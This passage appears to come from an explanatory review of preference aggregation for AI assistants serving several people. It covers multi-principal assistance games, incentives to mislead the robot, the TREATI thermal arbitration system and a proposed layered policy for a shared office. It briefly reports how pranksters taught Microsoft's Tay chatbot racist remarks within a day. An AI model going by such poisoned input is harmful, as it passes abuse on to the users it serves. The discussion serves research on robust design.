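Waiting two years to expand the hotel gives the highest total, although Alice would rather expand now and Bob would rather never expand. An assistant needs memory to carry out this plan, because the hotel looks the same every year until it is expanded. Without memory, the assistant could expand with a probability of a quarter each year, for an expected total of about 13.7. Bahmani and colleagues prove that counting the steps is enough to reach the best total in general, and that a computer can find such a plan efficiently unless two people's discount rates are extremely close. Finding the best plan without memory is NP-hard, so no known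 method does it quickly in every large case.

Flatmates face a similar choice when deciding whether to spend shared money on insulation. Adding up their preferences gives an impatient person less influence over later years, so the plan eventually follows the most patient flatmate. That may be unfair to someone who is impatient because they are ill and need a warmer room this winter.

### Assistance games with several people

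In an assistance game, a robot tries to help a person whose goals it must infer from what the person does. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to several people with different goals. The robot first watches each person act for a while, then chooses for all of them, for example by maximising the sum of their rewards or the reward of whoever is worst off.

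A person who has a robot to themselves generally wants it to learn their true preferences, but in a group each person can gain by exaggerating how much they care about something. Fickinger and colleagues proved that Gibbard's result applies when people care little about the actions the robot learns from compared with what it does afterwards. Under that result, the only fixed rules that never reward misleading behaviour are those with two possible outcomes and those that let one person decide. In a small simulated world with two people, they calculated that one person's best strategy was to be honest when the other valued some of the same things and to mislead the robot when the other valued none of them.

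Their solution is to make people experience the settings they demonstrate. Suppose each worker in the example office spends a trial period alone in a room and sets its temperature freely, and the office then uses the mean of the five choices. To warm the office by 1 °C, the fifth worker would have to make their own room 5 °C warmer than they like. If discomfort is proportional to the distance from a person's preferred temperature, exaggerating is worthwhile only if the office keeps the setting for more than five times as long as the trial. A one-week trial would therefore deter exaggeration if the setting lasted a month, but not if it lasted a year.

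In a follow-up with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) proved that if people care enough about their own demonstrations, no rule rewards lying. In a vote among three people on three options, the share of preferences open to manipulation falls from a third to a ninth when a person's demonstration matters to them as much as the outcome. Their real-world example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Pranksters taught it racist remarks in less than a day, which the researchers think wouldn't have happened if it had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive posts have consequences.

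A robot that sees only each person's favourite choice can't reliably find the option with the highest total value. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would choose it. One proposal is for the robot to carry out each choice only once per person, so that people go on to reveal their second and third choices. This gives a fairly weak guarantee, because the worst-case shortfall from the highest total grows with the number of options.

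These results are about honesty and don't make the outcome fair. Even if all five workers were honest, a robot that minimised the sum of distances would set the office to 22 °C every day. A guest or a bedridden patient may also be unable to demonstrate anything.

### Unequal claims

Most of these models take the people and their weights as given. Bahmani and colleagues point out that multiplying someone's rewards is enough to give them priority. If the system minimizes the sum of everyone's distances from their preferred temperature, a multiplier above four would give the fifth worker 26 °C. The result would be the same whether the worker received the multiplier for having a circulatory illness or for owning the company.

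Giving each person a single weight also fails to capture how their claim varies with the decision. A landlord may insist on enough heat to stop the pipes from freezing, but has a weak claim to choose a tenant's evening temperature. An employer can set the heating budget but still has duties to a disabled worker. A visitor has little say over the music but has the final say over whether their voice is recorded.

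*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) argues that different groups may deserve different weights at different stages of building an AI system. It proposes setting those weights democratically, perhaps through a council advised by experts, so that technical arguments can't override everyone else's views. It would also let the public decide whether to use AI for a given purpose at all. This is a good argument against hidden weights, but someone would still have to choose the council's members.

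Giving everyone's requests equal weight doesn't remove the influence of rank, because people may not say what they want. For *Towards Resolving Thermal Comfort Conflicts in Shared Spaces* (2021), Nadine von Frankenberg surveyed 100 people, 46% of whom disagreed with others about temperature at least once a month. One respondent was uncomfortable speaking up because of their low position in the company. Four kept quiet if they thought their request would leave others dissatisfied.

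### TREATI: recording the reasons

Von Frankenberg's system, TREATI, records why a room is at its current temperature. It borrows rationale management from software engineering, in which a team writes down the problem, the alternatives, the arguments for each and the decision. When a vote or sensor reading indicates a conflict, TREATI looks for causes such as sun or a draught, compares possible responses and proposes one. Occupants can review the decision.

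In one imagined case, most people in an open-plan office want it warmer, while a domineering boss in a suit loudly demands that it be cooler. TREATI proposes raising the temperature from 21 to 23 °C, closing the blind beside the boss, turning on another colleague's fan and shutting a draughty door. The facility manager then approves the changes. The boss gets some relief, but his rank and complaints carry no extra weight.

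The full account is a dissertation by the same researcher, von Frankenberg und Ludwigsdorff (2022), *Rationale Management for Event-Based Arbitration of Thermal Quality in Shared Spaces*. It scores each response by estimated satisfaction (60%), energy use (20%), fairness (10%) and the effort required of people (10%). In 10,849 simulated conflicts among up to 12 occupants, average satisfaction was 89% with TREATI, 69% with a controller based on the predicted mean vote and 66% with no change in temperature. Average fairness, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 79, 37 and 16, respectively. The simulations did not show the expected energy savings.

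TREATI had a large advantage because it could choose either of the other two methods whenever that scored best. Satisfaction made up most of the score. TREATI also treats minorities less generously than its fairness figure suggests. In 632 conflicts, nine occupants wanted no change and three wanted one. TREATI left the thermostat alone every time and suggested personal measures such as different clothes, a drink, a fan or a heater. Estimated satisfaction in these cases averaged 96%, but that depends on whether real people would accept such suggestions.

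The pandemic prevented a trial with real occupants, so there is no evidence of how users respond to the reasons. Explanations might have helped in the smartSDH trial, where some people mistook a correct light level for an error. But explanations can also expose private facts. If a screen in a five-person office shows that the room is warmer for medical reasons, the other four workers can easily guess whose reasons they are.

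### A layered policy for the example office

Since each rule fails in some version of the example office, a controller could combine them. The following policy is a proposal, and nobody has tested it as a whole:

1. Look for a setting that everyone accepts.
2. If there isn't one, look for extra options, such as a heated chair or a separate zone.
3. Exclude settings that cross a protected limit.
4. Choose the remaining setting with the smallest total discomfort.
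5. Keep track of who loses, and favour anyone who loses repeatedly.
6. Ask the group when reasonable rules give clearly different answers.

Leaving the last step aside for now, the policy gives these results if total discomfort is the sum of distances:

| Version of the office | What decides | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone tolerates 2 °C either way | A setting all accept | 24 °C |
| Everyone tolerates 1.5 °C, and the fifth worker has a heating device of average strength | An extra option | 22.6 °C |
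| No device, and the fifth worker has a medical need | A protected limit | 23.5 °C |
| No device and no medical need | Smallest total | 22 °C |
| The same, after four cold days | The record of losses | 24.5 °C for one day |

The protected limit here is the agreement that, when anyone has a medical need, the temperature will move toward what they need, as far as the others can tolerate. Based on the record of losses, the fifth worker gets one day in five at the coolest temperature the others accept.

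Looking for a setting that everyone accepts gives people a reason to claim to be fussier or more tolerant than they are. An honest fifth worker with no device or medical need gets 22 °C. If they claim to accept anything from 23.5 °C upwards, all five appear to accept 23.5 °C, and the room warms by 1.5 °C. The others can cancel this by claiming that 23 °C is their upper limit. Asking for tolerance ranges in advance, and letting people change them only occasionally, would reduce the gaming without ending it.

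Extra options cost money and usually leave the minority to adjust. An assistant could also keep suggesting them to avoid a hard decision. A guest who objects to being recorded hasn't consented just because the assistant offers them a seat further from the microphone.

Protected limits have to apply to the first two steps as well as the third, because the people they protect may be absent. Everyone in a room might agree to record a conversation next door, or to play music that keeps a neighbour awake. People may then try to present every strong preference as a right, so someone has to decide which claims qualify, and two valid claims can still conflict.

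The setting with the least total discomfort depends on how the designer measures discomfort, a choice that can change the temperature in the example office by 1.5 °C. For options without a natural order, such as musical styles, the assistant would need ratings, which people can inflate.

Tracking losses gives the fifth worker some comfortable days, but a utilitarian will object that the other four are all uncomfortable on those days. Total discomfort on the fifth worker's day is 11.5 degrees instead of 4, which raises the five-day average from 4 to 5.5. That seems reasonable, since it is still much less than the 10 degrees a day of a fixed 24 °C. A stronger objection is that an employer could use the record to see who complains and how often. Credit for past losses also doesn't help someone who loses a one-time decision.

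The assistant should rarely ask the group. In the example office the main rules disagree every day, so the assistant should ask for a standing rule and ask again only when the people or circumstances change. It should ask all five workers, since Du's audit suggests that whoever picks the rule can pick the result. But if four of the five vote for the smallest total, the decision is still majority rule.

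The policy could require more than a simple majority to weaken the protected limits or the record of losses, though that also makes bad rules harder to change. A team could instead agree on its rules when it forms, before anyone has a side to defend. This would work less well in an office where people have worked together for years, because everyone already knows who feels the cold.
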